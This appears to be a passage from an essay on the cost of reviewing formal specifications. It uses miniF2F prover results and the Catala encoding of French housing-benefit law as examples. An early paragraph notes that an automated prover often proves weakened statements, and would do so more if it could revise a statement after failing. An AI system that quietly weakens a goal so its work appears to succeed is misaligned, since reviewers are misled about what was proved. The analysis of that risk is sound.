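On the miniF2F benchmark, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 58 percent of the oversimplified statements that Ospanov and colleagues identified, but only 21 percent of the corrected versions. If 200 of 1,000 statements were oversimplified and the rest were faithful, the same success rates would yield proofs of 116 oversimplified statements and 168 faithful ones. Oversimplified statements would then make up 41 percent of those proved, up from 20 percent of the original set.

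The share would be even higher for famous open problems, because a system rarely proves the real theorem but may easily prove a weakened one. It would rise further if the system could revise the statement after a failed attempt. A reviewer who receives a statement with a proof should therefore use a larger d than the general error rate suggests. For the finite groups, the same effect helps the reviewer.

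Settling the statement before the prover starts can avoid the problem, as contributors to Formal Conjectures do. The Yang–Mills committee achieved much the same thing afterwards by writing tests that OpenAI had not chosen.

### Benefit rules and the programs that apply them

In law, reading the specification usually saves much less time. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani encoded 106 pages of legal text on France's housing benefits in Catala, producing about 7,000 lines of code. The project took 170 hours, or about 1.6 hours per page, including 50 hours that a lawyer and a programmer spent working together. A proficient encoder would need a similar amount of time, 21 to 27 working days, at the rate of four or five pages a day quoted in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*.

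The 7,000 lines are the specification, and they are also nearly the whole program. The program works out what a household should receive by looking up its rent, income and family situation and applying the rules. This involves no long chain of reasoning that a proof checker could check in a reviewer's place. To know whether the rules are right, a reviewer has to compare all 7,000 lines with the legal text. In the cost model, c_s then equals c_a, d equals e and r equals q, so the two routes have the same cost.

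Mike Dodds's *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), written for Galois, a company that applies formal methods, opens by distinguishing things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. Checking a 17-million-line proof by hand would be expensive, but computers can now do it with little human labor. Deciding what a legislature meant by "undue hardship" is difficult, and faster proof checkers don't make it easier.

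The stakes in benefit law are also high. If a mistake affected one in a thousand of the 5.5 million people who receive French housing benefits, and a caseworker needed half an hour to correct each case, the corrections alone would take 2,750 hours. This is more than the 2,170 hours at which the formal route stopped saving time in the first illustration, where the statement took only 5 hours to read.

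An agency can still save time by proving short properties about its program, such as that no household loses more than 100 euros of benefit by earning one euro more. An official can review such a property in minutes, and the proof covers every household. But a program can satisfy the property and still leave out an exception in the written rules, so the agency would have to review the 7,000 lines as well.

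A formal specification saves more review work when several programs apply the same rules. If France's family benefits fund had one reviewed specification of the housing rules, a computer could in principle check both its old and newer software against that specification, and nobody would have to compare each program with the law separately.

Sharing definitions also makes it worthwhile to review them more carefully. Suppose ten agencies each spend 5 hours reviewing their own definition of "household", and each reviewer has a 45 percent chance of catching a mistake, so a mistake in any one definition has a 55 percent chance of getting through. If the agencies share a single definition and all ten reviewers check it independently, the total time is the same, but the chance falls to 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25 percent. Any mistake that gets through will affect all ten agencies, but the lower risk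 more than makes up for this as long as the reviewers don't all misread the law in the same way.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the work of building and maintaining reusable formal libraries, and that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice.

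A legal library would need more maintenance than a mathematical one, because a legislature can change the definition of a household at any time, while the Riemann hypothesis will mean the same thing in ten years. At the pace of the French project, an amendment to ten pages would take about 16 hours to encode, plus the time for a new review. This estimate may be too low, because one amended definition can affect rules elsewhere. The encoders of the British Nationality Act, for example, had to add dates throughout their program to handle a section on legitimacy.
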